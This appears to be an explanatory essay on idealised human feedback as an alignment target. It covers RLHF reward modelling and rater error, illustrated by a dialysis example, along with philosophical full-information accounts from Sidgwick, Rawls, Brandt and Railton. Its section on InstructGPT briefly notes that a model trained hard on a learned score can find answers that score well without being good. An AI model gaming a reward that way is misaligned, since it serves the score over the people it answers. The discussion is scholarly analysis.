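# Idealised human feedback: full information, reflection and experience as the standard for AI alignment

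## How raters' judgements become an AI system's aim

Idealised human feedback is a proposed standard for training AI systems. Developers already train and test chatbots using the judgements of raters, people who score or compare a system's outputs. Those judgements express actual preferences, meaning what a person prefers now, with the information and experience they have. The proposal is to aim the system instead at idealised preferences, which are what the same people would prefer under better conditions, for instance if they knew more, had thought for longer or had lived through the options. It responds to a weakness in present practice, since raters often judge quickly and on subjects they know little about. One difficulty with the proposal is that nobody can observe an idealised preference directly.

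### Compare, predict, optimise

The usual way to train an AI on raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, which took them three to five seconds on average. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a hand-written rule.

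OpenAI carried the method over to general instructions in ordinary language with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The company hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers for the model to imitate. The feedback loop proper then has three steps:

1. Raters compare outputs. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
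2. A reward model learns to predict the comparisons. This is a second neural network, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
3. The system trains to score highly. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the system towards answers with higher scores.

OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in the last step of training. The reward model had replaced the raters by then, so the result depended on what it had learned from their judgements.

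The link between a rater's choice and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, and P is the chance that a rater prefers A to B. The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that only the gap matters. Adding 10 to every reward, for example, does not change the predictions.

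Fitting penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it gave answer A a 73% chance of being chosen, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chooses A and about 1.31 when the rater chooses B. Over many comparisons, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted chances match how often raters chose each answer. So if 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores settles close to 1.

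The formula treats disagreement as noise around a hidden score. A gap of 1 can come from a population in which 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B, or from one in which everyone is unsure and picks A 73% of the time, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two. This matters in practice because InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by a single person. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted chance of either choice at 95%. This corrects for slips but not for a mistake that most raters share, because in the data a shared mistake looks like a preference. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, adds that the approach presumes that preferences exist and fit into one number, although they drift over time and depend on context.

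A further term in the training objective penalises InstructGPT for drifting far from the model it started as. OpenAI added it because a system trained hard enough to maximise a learned score can find answers that score well without being good. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with over 100 times fewer parameters to that GPT-3. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claims only that the procedure fits the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its raters and researchers, and makes no claim about human values at large.

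Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that the balance between human comparisons and comparisons made by other AI models is not public for the latest systems, so it is hard to know how much the leading ones still rely on human comparisons. He also points out that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

### A rater who has never had dialysis

Suppose a patient with failing kidneys asks a chatbot whether to have haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood and returns it to the body, at home or in a clinic. The system drafts answer A, which leans towards the clinic, where trained staff run the machine, and answer B, which leans towards home, where the patient has more control over the day. A healthy rater who has never had dialysis finds the clinic safe-sounding and the idea of a machine in the bedroom frightening, so she picks A. If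 73 raters in 100 do the same, the reward model scores answer A about one point higher, without recording why they chose it, and training pushes the system towards the clinic for later patients as well.

Three different things may be wrong with her judgement.

A rater comparing home and hospital dialysis may lack facts. Haemodialysis typically takes around four hours, three times a week, according to NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Doing it at home means fewer hospital visits but more training. The charity Kidney Care UK explains that a trained relative, friend or carer can help with the sessions, and its leaflet *Home haemodialysis* puts the initial training at around four weeks. A rater who pictures a patient sent home alone with a machine and a manual is therefore comparing the wrong options. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise,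 but that instruction only helps a rater who notices that she lacks it. False beliefs are worse than missing ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, contends that raters reward the response that feels right given what they already believe, even though the same people say they want accuracy.

She may also have all the facts but not have thought about them. *Exploration of treatment burden through examination of workload and patient capacity*, a review of qualitative studies of patients starting treatment, found that home treatment brings considerably more work but disrupts life less and makes it easier to keep a job. It also found that some clinic patients value the regular company of fellow patients. Reading a leaflet can't settle how to weigh that company against freedom. In *Factors influencing home dialysis choice in Scandinavia*, a survey of 269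 patients and 185 professionals, independence was the top reason for choosing home dialysis, but many respondents still found the decision hard. A rater who spends half a minute on the question may not have a view on this trade-off yet. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds on the idea that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences by reflecting, rather than simply looking them up.

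The rater also has no experience of what she is judging. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, repeatedly measured people's moods during daily life and found no evidence that haemodialysis patients were less happy than healthy people. Healthy people asked to forecast those moods did not anticipate how far patients adapt. But *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, which followed 156 patients with four telephone questionnaires a day for a week, found that many clinic patients reported worse fatigue and mood after their sessions. These findings can both be true if the hours after treatment are bad and the rest of the week is ordinary. An inexperienced rater could therefore overestimate how unhappy patients are in general and not know how they feel in the evening after a session. Neither study shows whether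 answer A or answer B is better for this patient.

These shortfalls can occur separately and call for different remedies. Reading supplies missing facts, while reflection takes time and perhaps good questions from someone else. Neither remedy reliably supplies experience. A kidney nurse may know every fact and have reflected for years without ever having been on dialysis, while someone ten years into clinic dialysis has experienced one option but not the other. "What the rater would prefer if she were better placed" is therefore not a definite standard until one specifies which shortfall to repair, and how far.

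### What else the aim could be

Raters' preferences are only one candidate for what an AI system should aim at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six, and the dialysis patient shows how they come apart:

- Instructions: the system does what the patient literally tells it to do. If she asks for a one-word answer, she gets one word.
- Expressed intentions: it does what she means, which is presumably to help her choose well.
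- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers. If she has a record of missing hospital appointments, it may infer that she wants to stay at home.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed.
- Interests: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking, counting such things as health, security, autonomy and relationships.
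- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. The claims of a husband who would have to help with every session now count too.

Gabriel has practical doubts about revealed preferences. Many different sets of goals would produce the same behaviour, so inferring goals from behaviour requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour is also informative only about choices that people actually face, which leaves out rare but important ones, such as those in emergencies or between kinds of dialysis. More fundamentally, he sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should decide what an AI system ought to do. People want things that harm them, because they do not know the effects, are addicted or heavily discount the future. They also want to restrict how other people live, and sometimes to hurt them. People adapt to deprivation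 too. Someone who has had little all her life may have stopped wanting more, in which case a system that satisfies her preferences helps to keep her deprived.

Gabriel means preferences revealed by people's conduct in their own lives, whereas a rater judges an answer meant for somebody else, so a rater's comparison is not quite a revealed preference in this sense. OpenAI's stated target for InstructGPT was the user's intention, which the rater had to guess from the prompt alone. If anything, this extra step makes the problem worse, because the objections from ignorance and prejudice still apply in full and the rater lacks the patient's own knowledge of her life.

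Gabriel grants that using informed preferences would remove many errors that come from poor information and poor reasoning, but he raises two difficulties. First, someone has to correct the preferences that people actually show, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. Second, a fully informed, perfectly logical person can still want to harm herself or others, since information and logic are compatible with any goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people have preferences at several levels, it is unclear which level has authority, and that if interaction with an AI system shapes what people want, the system helps to produce the signal it is trained to satisfy.

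Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could, on reflection, endorse as fair. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues later argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society, which no single person's preferences could settle, however well informed.

### Two uses of an idealised judgement

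Suppose now that the rater has read everything, thought for a month and somehow lived with both kinds of dialysis, and she prefers answer B. One might draw two quite different conclusions from this.

On the defining use, her idealised judgement makes answer B better. In an election, similarly, the candidate with the most votes wins because of the votes, so it makes no sense to say that the voters were wrong about who won. Philosophers' full-information accounts of a person's good use idealised wishes in this way. On the evidential use, her judgement is a good sign that answer B is better, but something else makes it better, such as how the patient's life goes. Similarly, when a panel of doctors agrees on a diagnosis, their agreement is strong evidence, but a blood test can still show that they are wrong.

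The choice between these uses changes what counts as an objection. Suppose patients who followed answer B turned out lonelier and sicker than those who followed answer A. On the evidential use, this counts directly against the idealised rater's preference for B. On the defining use, it counts only if she did not know about it or would have cared; if she knew and still preferred B, there is no further standard by which she could be mistaken. Or suppose two equally reasonable ways of idealising her lead to opposite answers. On the evidential use, this is a reason to be less confident and look for other evidence, but it is much more serious on the defining use, because the definition has failed to pick out an answer. The defining use also requires the conditions of idealisation to be spelled out exactly, while the evidential use requires only rough improvements that make judgements more reliable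 on the whole.

The literature treats human judgements both as evidence and as the definition of an AI system's task, usually without labelling either view. Gabriel treats revealed preferences as evidence when he remarks that they may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. Christiano and colleagues use feedback "to define the task", though the task it defines may still be a bad one. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) deliberately use the term "reward models" because these models serve as a target for optimisation and are not an accurate picture of human values.

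The mathematics of RLHF is the same whether raters' choices are treated as evidence of the right aim or as defining it. This causes trouble because a developer may regard the choices only as evidence and still train a system to aim almost entirely at the resulting score. The penalty for drifting from the original model is one of the few parts of the method where the developer's distrust of the score has any effect.

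Some critics would give preferences neither role. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the "preferentist" approach, a term it takes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. This approach assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make those systems safe. *Position* accepts that asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs proved false improves on ordinary feedback, but objects that this still makes accuracy a matter of preference when it should depend on reality.

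### The rival views

Defenders of actual judgements would keep training systems on what raters prefer now and focus on collecting those judgements well. Under a full-information standard, the aim would be what people would want for their actual selves if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. Proponents of extended reflection would aim at what people would conclude after much longer thought, possibly with help from AI systems. Advocates of hindsight feedback would ask raters to judge only after they had seen or lived through the consequences, or watched a simulation of them. Others would replace preferences with another aim, such as people's interests, factual accuracy or principles that people with different values can accept.

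## The case for using raters' actual judgements

Developers can observe raters' actual judgements directly instead of inferring them. They can count how many raters chose an answer, show the same people the same pair a month later, and let an outside team repeat the exercise with other raters. They can also check the reward model by holding back some comparisons during training and seeing whether the model predicts them. Gabriel has doubts about revealed preferences, but he grants that they rest on data an AI system can access and that welfare economists have studied them well.

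A claim about what raters would choose if they knew more can't be checked in the same way. Suppose a developer claims that most of the dialysis raters who chose answer A (the clinic) would switch to answer B (home) if they were properly informed. Nobody can ask the informed raters, because they don't exist. Whoever works out their answer decides what the system learns but attributes the decision to the raters.

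### Who does the correcting

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that methods for eliciting preferences often assume that people have consistent preferences and report them with a little random noise. Real people don't always fit this assumption. When researchers ask how to allocate donor kidneys, for example, respondents can become indecisive because the answer has moral implications.

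To correct for such effects, a developer would seem to need a model in which they hide a person's "true" values. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open. The kidney case suggests that the loss of information is a real risk, because hesitation may be a sign that the choice is hard, and a developer who treats it as noise loses that information.

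A model of biased labelling that Dai and Fleisig (2024) propose in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* helps to show how abuse could work. A rater scores an answer by adding up its features:

reported score = θ₁w₁a₁ + θ₂w₂a₂ + …

Here a is how much of a feature the answer has, θ is how much the rater really cares about that feature, and w is a distortion, such as a cognitive bias. The rater's true utility does not depend on w. But her choices depend on θ and w only through their product, θw, so we cannot tell from her choices how much of that product is due to bias.

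Suppose answer A offers one unit more safety than answer B and one unit less independence, and the raters' choices fit a weight of 2 on safety and 1 on independence. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1 in A's favour, so A wins about 73% of the time. A developer who believes that fear has doubled the weight on safety will halve it to 1, and the gap falls to 0. A developer who believes that fear has quadrupled the weight will reduce it to 0.5, which makes the gap 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so B wins about 62% of the time. All three readings fit the raters' choices equally well. Dai and Fleisig suggest planning for the worst case among the values of θ and w that fit the data. This guards against a convenient choice of w, but it still needs some assumption about how θ and w are related.

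Developers already have plenty of power, since they write the instructions, recruit the raters and pick the answers to compare. But outsiders can read published instructions and rerun a survey with other people, whereas no one can tell from the raters' choices that a developer picked the wrong w.

RLHF assumes that raters' choices reflect a hidden score, which Conitzer and colleagues call a ground-truth reward. This assumption is more awkward for the defender, because someone who doubts that there are true values behind behavioural effects can't then rely on a true reward behind the noise. I think the defender's best response is to treat the fitted score as a summary of choices and judge it by rules that don't assume a hidden truth.

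Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, supplies such rules. One is unanimity, which requires A to score higher than B if every rater prefers A to B.

### Purified preferences

Economists who assess policies by people's preferences have had much the same argument. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes a growing body of work on whether they can keep treating individual preferences as sovereign while accepting the findings of behavioural research.

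When people's judgements are inconsistent, it can be hard to tell which one is mistaken. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money. Many behavioural economists would attribute such inconsistencies to error and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They agree that the gap seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

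They argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a reasoner inside the person who has consistent preferences but is trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists have explained much about the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. Identifying the agent with slow, reflective thinking rather than fast, automatic thinking does not solve this problem. Reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support the automatic kind, so we cannot assume that it would produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

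The main thought experiment in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" concerns Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, perfect self-control and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless some formula converts health and enjoyment into a single quantity, he may conclude that neither is better overall. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent dish, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference, he would have to invent one rather than discover one that Joe already had. The example shows that removing every error of reasoning need not uncover a settled preference, though it does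 not prove that people lack them.

The same dispute arises in medicine. A physician might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. Some economists would fit a psychological model to the answers, remove the part that looks like a misperception of probabilities, and act on the rest. Infante and colleagues object that people may weigh risks this way without having false beliefs about the odds, which such questions state outright. They would accept the same calculation as "regularisation", which means adjusting the data to fit a usable model without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted.

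A reward model also regularises raters' judgements, because it gives each answer a single number and so cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) favours imposing this kind of consistency, arguing that a system that only imitates people will copy their lapses. But changing any one of the three preferences would make them consistent, so consistency alone does not determine which one to change.

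Those who would correct only clear mistakes have a better reply, which is that some cases are fairly uncontroversial, as Infante and colleagues themselves concede. If energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, a customer who accidentally picks the more expensive one has made a mistake by her own standards, and we can confirm this by comparing the prices.

Thaler and Sunstein defend "nudges", which change how options are presented, on the grounds that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, finds this test clear enough when people already have a preference and need help acting on it, or when they struggle with self-control. The test is harder to apply when the nudge shapes the preference. In an example that Collins (2018) quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Mary's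 default is a cheap health plan and she is content to keep it, but she would have been equally content with a different default. For such cases, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly or looking at what informed, active choosers typically select. Sugden answers that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves", and that their argument would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one.

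Other defenders try to do without the inner agent. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made when a person could not properly attend to or process the information, and rely on the rest only where they do not change with context, which leaves some options unranked. Bernheim (2021) later responded to Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. That avoids the inner agent, but a student could consistently value the mug at either price.

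The critique also has less force against people who use preferences only as evidence of well-being. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that satisfying preferences often contributes to well-being but does not constitute it, and he would purify preferences to make them a better guide. In a later reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. The dispute supports correcting a rater's judgement only when she already accepts the standard by which she went wrong and the right answer does not depend on her tastes.

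### A preference held three times in four

Inconsistent answers need not be mistakes. People often construct their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. On the random-utility reading, how much someone likes an option varies between occasions, and how often she picks it indicates how strongly she prefers it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) criticises current practice but accepts that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. In the Bradley-Terry formula, choosing A three times as often as B corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

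Training can still turn this weak 3-to-1 preference into a near-certainty. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With the usual penalty for drifting from that model, ideal training would produce a model that gives A over B at odds of 3^(1/β) to 1, where β is the weight on the penalty. If β is 1, the odds are 3 to 1, matching the rater's choices. If β is 0.1, they are about 59,000 to 1, and B almost never appears. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out relevant considerations. A defender of actual judgements therefore has reason to care about how the model is optimised as well as the data it is trained on.

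Ghafouri and colleagues identify two cases that look the same as a real but weak preference under the random-utility reading. One is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, and the other is variation that depends on the wording or order of the options. Suppose a rater with no opinion picks the first answer 75% of the time. If A always comes first, she appears to have a weak preference for it, but if the developer randomises the order, she picks A 50% of the time on average.

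Wording is harder to deal with. A rater might always pick the clinic when the question mentions risk, and pick it half the time otherwise. She would then pick the clinic 75% of the time if half the questions mentioned risk, but 55% of the time if one in ten did. The strength of her measured preference therefore depends on the mix of questions, which the developer chooses. Matching the mix to what users ask seems the most defensible choice, and it does not require a view on which wording reveals her true preference.

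More elaborate noise models, with separate parameters for each rater, could account for some of these patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative as long as the framing stays fixed. The random-utility defence therefore still holds only for raters who have considerations to weigh.

### How far repairs can go

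Defenders of actual judgements can accept that some ratings are mistaken and try to reduce the errors. Larger samples reduce chance error. Clearer instructions help when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Attention checks catch some careless raters, although Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed them. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes other options: giving more weight to consistent raters, having raters discuss a case before they label it, asking how confident they are, and modelling their fatigue.

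This view allows feedback to be improved as long as every judgement in the data is one that somebody gave. For example, a tired rater can be allowed to rest and then asked again. Estimating what she would have said if rested breaks this condition because it is extrapolation, which means working out what people would want after an improvement that has not taken place.

Dropping some raters is a borderline case between using raters' actual judgements and correcting them. The remaining judgements are all real, but the result can depend heavily on which raters are dropped. In one dataset, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer can at least set an attention check in advance, without knowing which answers it will remove. A rule that drops anyone who overrates the clinic in effect corrects their answers. Giving experienced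 raters more weight raises a similar problem. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it breaks anonymity, the democratic rule that everyone's vote counts equally, and they leave open whether that rule should apply to AI development.

The objection to unaccountable correction is weaker if the rater has the last word. *Aggregation* recommends that an AI system which overrides a user's preferences should be open about when and why, interfere as little as possible and let the user insist on her original choice. A developer could likewise point out a suspected mistake to a rater and let her keep or change her answer. If she changes it, the new answer is her actual judgement. Developers can also avoid idealising preferences by aligning the assistant with norms for its role instead, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes.

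### The dialysis raters again

The rater who pictures a patient sent home without help has made a similar mistake to the energy customer's. The developer can give her the missing facts, let her choose again and record the result. But her wish to have trained staff nearby depends on how she weighs safety against freedom, which facts alone can't settle. A developer who overrules her on this replaces her weighting with his own.

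Even supplying facts gives the developer some influence over raters. A leaflet that dwells on fatigue after clinic sessions may push them towards home treatment, while one that dwells on the company of fellow patients may push them towards the clinic. But other people can read the leaflet, object to it and repeat the comparison with a different one.

The view has most trouble with errors that raters share. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 73% figure from about 4.4 percentage points to about 0.4. But if healthy people fail to foresee how far patients adapt, as Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues found, the larger sample only measures their misjudgement more precisely. A developer could recruit dialysis patients instead, since their answers are actual judgements too, but many of them will have tried only one of the two options. Preferring their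 answers to those of healthy raters also means accepting that some actual judgements are better than others.

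## Philosophers' full-information accounts of what is good for a person

Anyone who ranks some judgements above others needs a reason. Philosophers have long worked on a version of this problem in trying to say what is good for a person. They wanted an account that depends on what she wants without treating everything she happens to want as good for her. Many settled on full-information accounts, according to which what is good for her is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed.

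Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two reasons for not relying on actual desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so the marriage won't benefit her. A man who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although he would love it. Sobel says that John Stuart Mill, who trusted the preferences of people fully acquainted with both options, helped inspire later accounts.

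### Foreseeing and fore-feeling

The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts from Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire. He objects that people often want things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. The bad effects are "fore-seen" but not "fore-felt", meaning that the thought of them does not move the person enough at the time. Even without bad effects, the thing may disappoint when it comes. People also learn to stop wanting what they can't have, such as perfect health, without thinking it any less good.

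Sidgwick therefore asks what someone would desire if she thought she could get it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. This forecast covers only the thing itself. For a person's good on the whole, it has to include consequences too, and Sidgwick thinks the consequences of the option she chooses are not enough, because a choice can change what a person goes on to want. A man who never regrets his choice may have become a "contented pig" when he could have become something better.

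His final definition avoids this. A man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course of action open to him. He uses his present desires to compare the life he would get with the lives he would miss. A dialysis patient's contentment after five years at a clinic is therefore not proof that the clinic was best for her, since those years may have changed what she wants. The worth of that contentment depends on how much she would have wanted it at the start, had she foreseen it.

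Sidgwick found this definition intelligible and noted that it involves only actual or hypothetical facts, with no judgement of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has authority over other desires. He therefore preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she considered only her own existence. Brandt and Railton later built on the purely factual version.

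Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, cites Sidgwick among many predecessors and applies the idea to whole lives. His definition of goodness has three stages. In the first, a good watch is one with the features it is rational to want in a watch, such as keeping accurate time without being too heavy. In the second, a watch is good for a particular person if it has the features it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances, abilities and plan of life. The third requires that her plan itself be rational, because a thing could perfectly serve a foolish plan.

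For Rawls, a plan is rational for a person, roughly, if she would choose it with "deliberative rationality". She would reflect carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what carrying out each plan would be like and which would best realise her more fundamental desires. She would make no errors of reasoning and would not be mistaken about what she really wants. Real people cannot do this, and Rawls advises them to deliberate only as long as the likely improvement is worth the effort. A person can therefore choose rationally on limited information and still miss what is best for her. The advice works less well for raters than for people planning their own lives, because the rater does the extra thinking and the user gets the benefit.

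### Repeated exposure to the facts

Richard Brandt, in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, tests desires individually with a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls to mind information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process. Loeb (1995) summarises the standard as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

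Suppose a man dislikes all dogs because one bit him when he was four. Learning once that most dogs are friendly may not change a dislike he acquired by association, so Brandt asks for repetition. If the dislike fades after the man has pictured friendly dogs often enough, Brandt counts it as irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, describes the procedure as an attempt to change idiosyncratic childhood associations like this one, partly by training people to notice differences between cases.

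Brandt requires the person to consider "all available relevant information", a term whose definition Velleman (1988) examines. Brandt counts information as available if the science of the day or publicly accessible evidence supports it, and as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. So he does not require omniscience, and what it is rational for someone to want can change as science advances.

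Brandt also wanted the reflection to be value-free. Nobody may praise or shame the person or tell her which desires are worthy, because the result should depend only on her and the facts. This would suit a developer who wants to correct raters' judgements without deciding what people ought to want. But a desire then passes or fails only on whether it persists. A deep-rooted fear could survive any number of repetitions and would then be rational, however it arose. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects on similar grounds that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

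As Loeb explains, Brandt then calls an action rational if a person with such desires would perform it when fully informed. He proposes replacing "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do", arguing that the new phrase keeps everything that was clear in the old one. Since he is proposing to replace an unclear idea, the objection that "best" ordinarily means something else does not by itself refute him.

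Sobel counts John Harsanyi and James Griffin among those who developed or endorsed full-information accounts. Harsanyi, an economist, needed a way to measure people's interests because his utilitarian ethics adds them up. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true preferences", which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose rationally. The third condition adds something to the first two, since a patient who has just heard her diagnosis may have all the facts and make no mistakes in reasoning, but be too frightened to choose well.

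For Griffin, an informed desire is one that a person forms by properly appreciating the nature of what she desires. If a patient wants home dialysis because it would give her more control over her day, understanding what such days would be like matters more than knowing the exact published survival figures.

### Lonnie and his adviser

All this idealising creates a problem, because the improved person may no longer need what the actual person needs. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with it by making the improved person an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that bear on them, and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. In simplified form, the account is:

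On one full-information account, X is good for a person, A, if and only if A+, a fully informed version of A, would want A to want X if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick and wants something familiar, but he is also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better and help with the homesickness too. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton also allows "seek" in place of "want", so Lonnie need not come to like clear fluids as long as he drinks them.

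Lonnie's guide should be what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were back in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself now, because becoming Lonnie-Plus has changed his situation. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information because he already has all of it. Applying that preference to Lonnie would imply that Lonnie has no interest in learning why he feels ill, but Lonnie-Plus can see that he would want this knowledge in Lonnie's position. Lonnie-Plus also takes Lonnie's tastes as they are. He knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and whether Lonnie could learn to like them, and he weighs this against the effects of staying dehydrated.

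Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his constitution and his tastes, and not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. He compares this to the decay of a uranium sample. If physics gives a certain rate of decay an objective probability of one in five, an ideally informed observer will also put the probability at one in five, but the observer's estimate does not explain why it is one in five.

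The adviser's wishes still define what counts as good for Lonnie, even though Railton's account resembles the evidential use of an idealised judgement, which treats the adviser as merely a reliable witness. The facts about Lonnie matter to his good because of how they would shape his adviser's wishes for him, and Railton offers no further standard by which a fully informed adviser could be wrong. Sobel says more plainly that on accounts of this kind the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals, given that it also aims to base value on natural facts independent of anyone's opinion.

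If facts about Lonnie determine what is good for him, he can learn about it without meeting an adviser. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk, feels much worse, and then buys some 7-Up because he recognises the sign in a shop window. By the next morning he feels much better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he falls ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help. Railton thinks that trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, though he adds that many people never discover some of their most basic interests. He uses this mechanism to predict, among other things, that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and that they will agree most where they are alike and where they can learn quickly from experience.

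### Applying the formula to a rater

Take again the healthy rater who compares answer A (the clinic) with answer B (home) for a dialysis patient. Applying Railton's formula to her task would take five steps:

1. Settle whose good is at stake. The answers are for the patient, so her adviser is Patient-Plus, a fully informed version of the patient. If a developer idealises the rater instead, he gets Rater-Plus, whose advice concerns the rater's own life. Perhaps the rater has a spare room, a husband who would gladly help and a liking for solitude, so that home treatment would be best for her. None of this may be true of the patient.
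2. Gather the facts. General facts about dialysis are not enough, because Patient-Plus also knows the patient's health, home, temperament and history, and how far she would adapt to either treatment. The rater usually has little more than the patient's question.
3. Make the facts equally vivid. A machine in the bedroom is easy to picture, while years of four-hour clinic sessions are not. Patient-Plus imagines both fully, including the evening after a bad session and a free afternoon at home. Railton gives being captivated by a few salient features of an option, or repelled by a few features of the alternatives, as a typical reason to doubt one's own desires.
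4. Remove errors of reasoning and leave the patient's circumstances alone. If she wants above all to keep her job and wrongly thinks that home treatment would stop her working, Patient-Plus corrects the mistake. But she does not pretend that the patient is braver or better organised than she is.
5. Ask Patient-Plus about the two answers, as well as the two treatments. She may want home treatment for the patient and still reject answer B because she knows that the patient would misread it.

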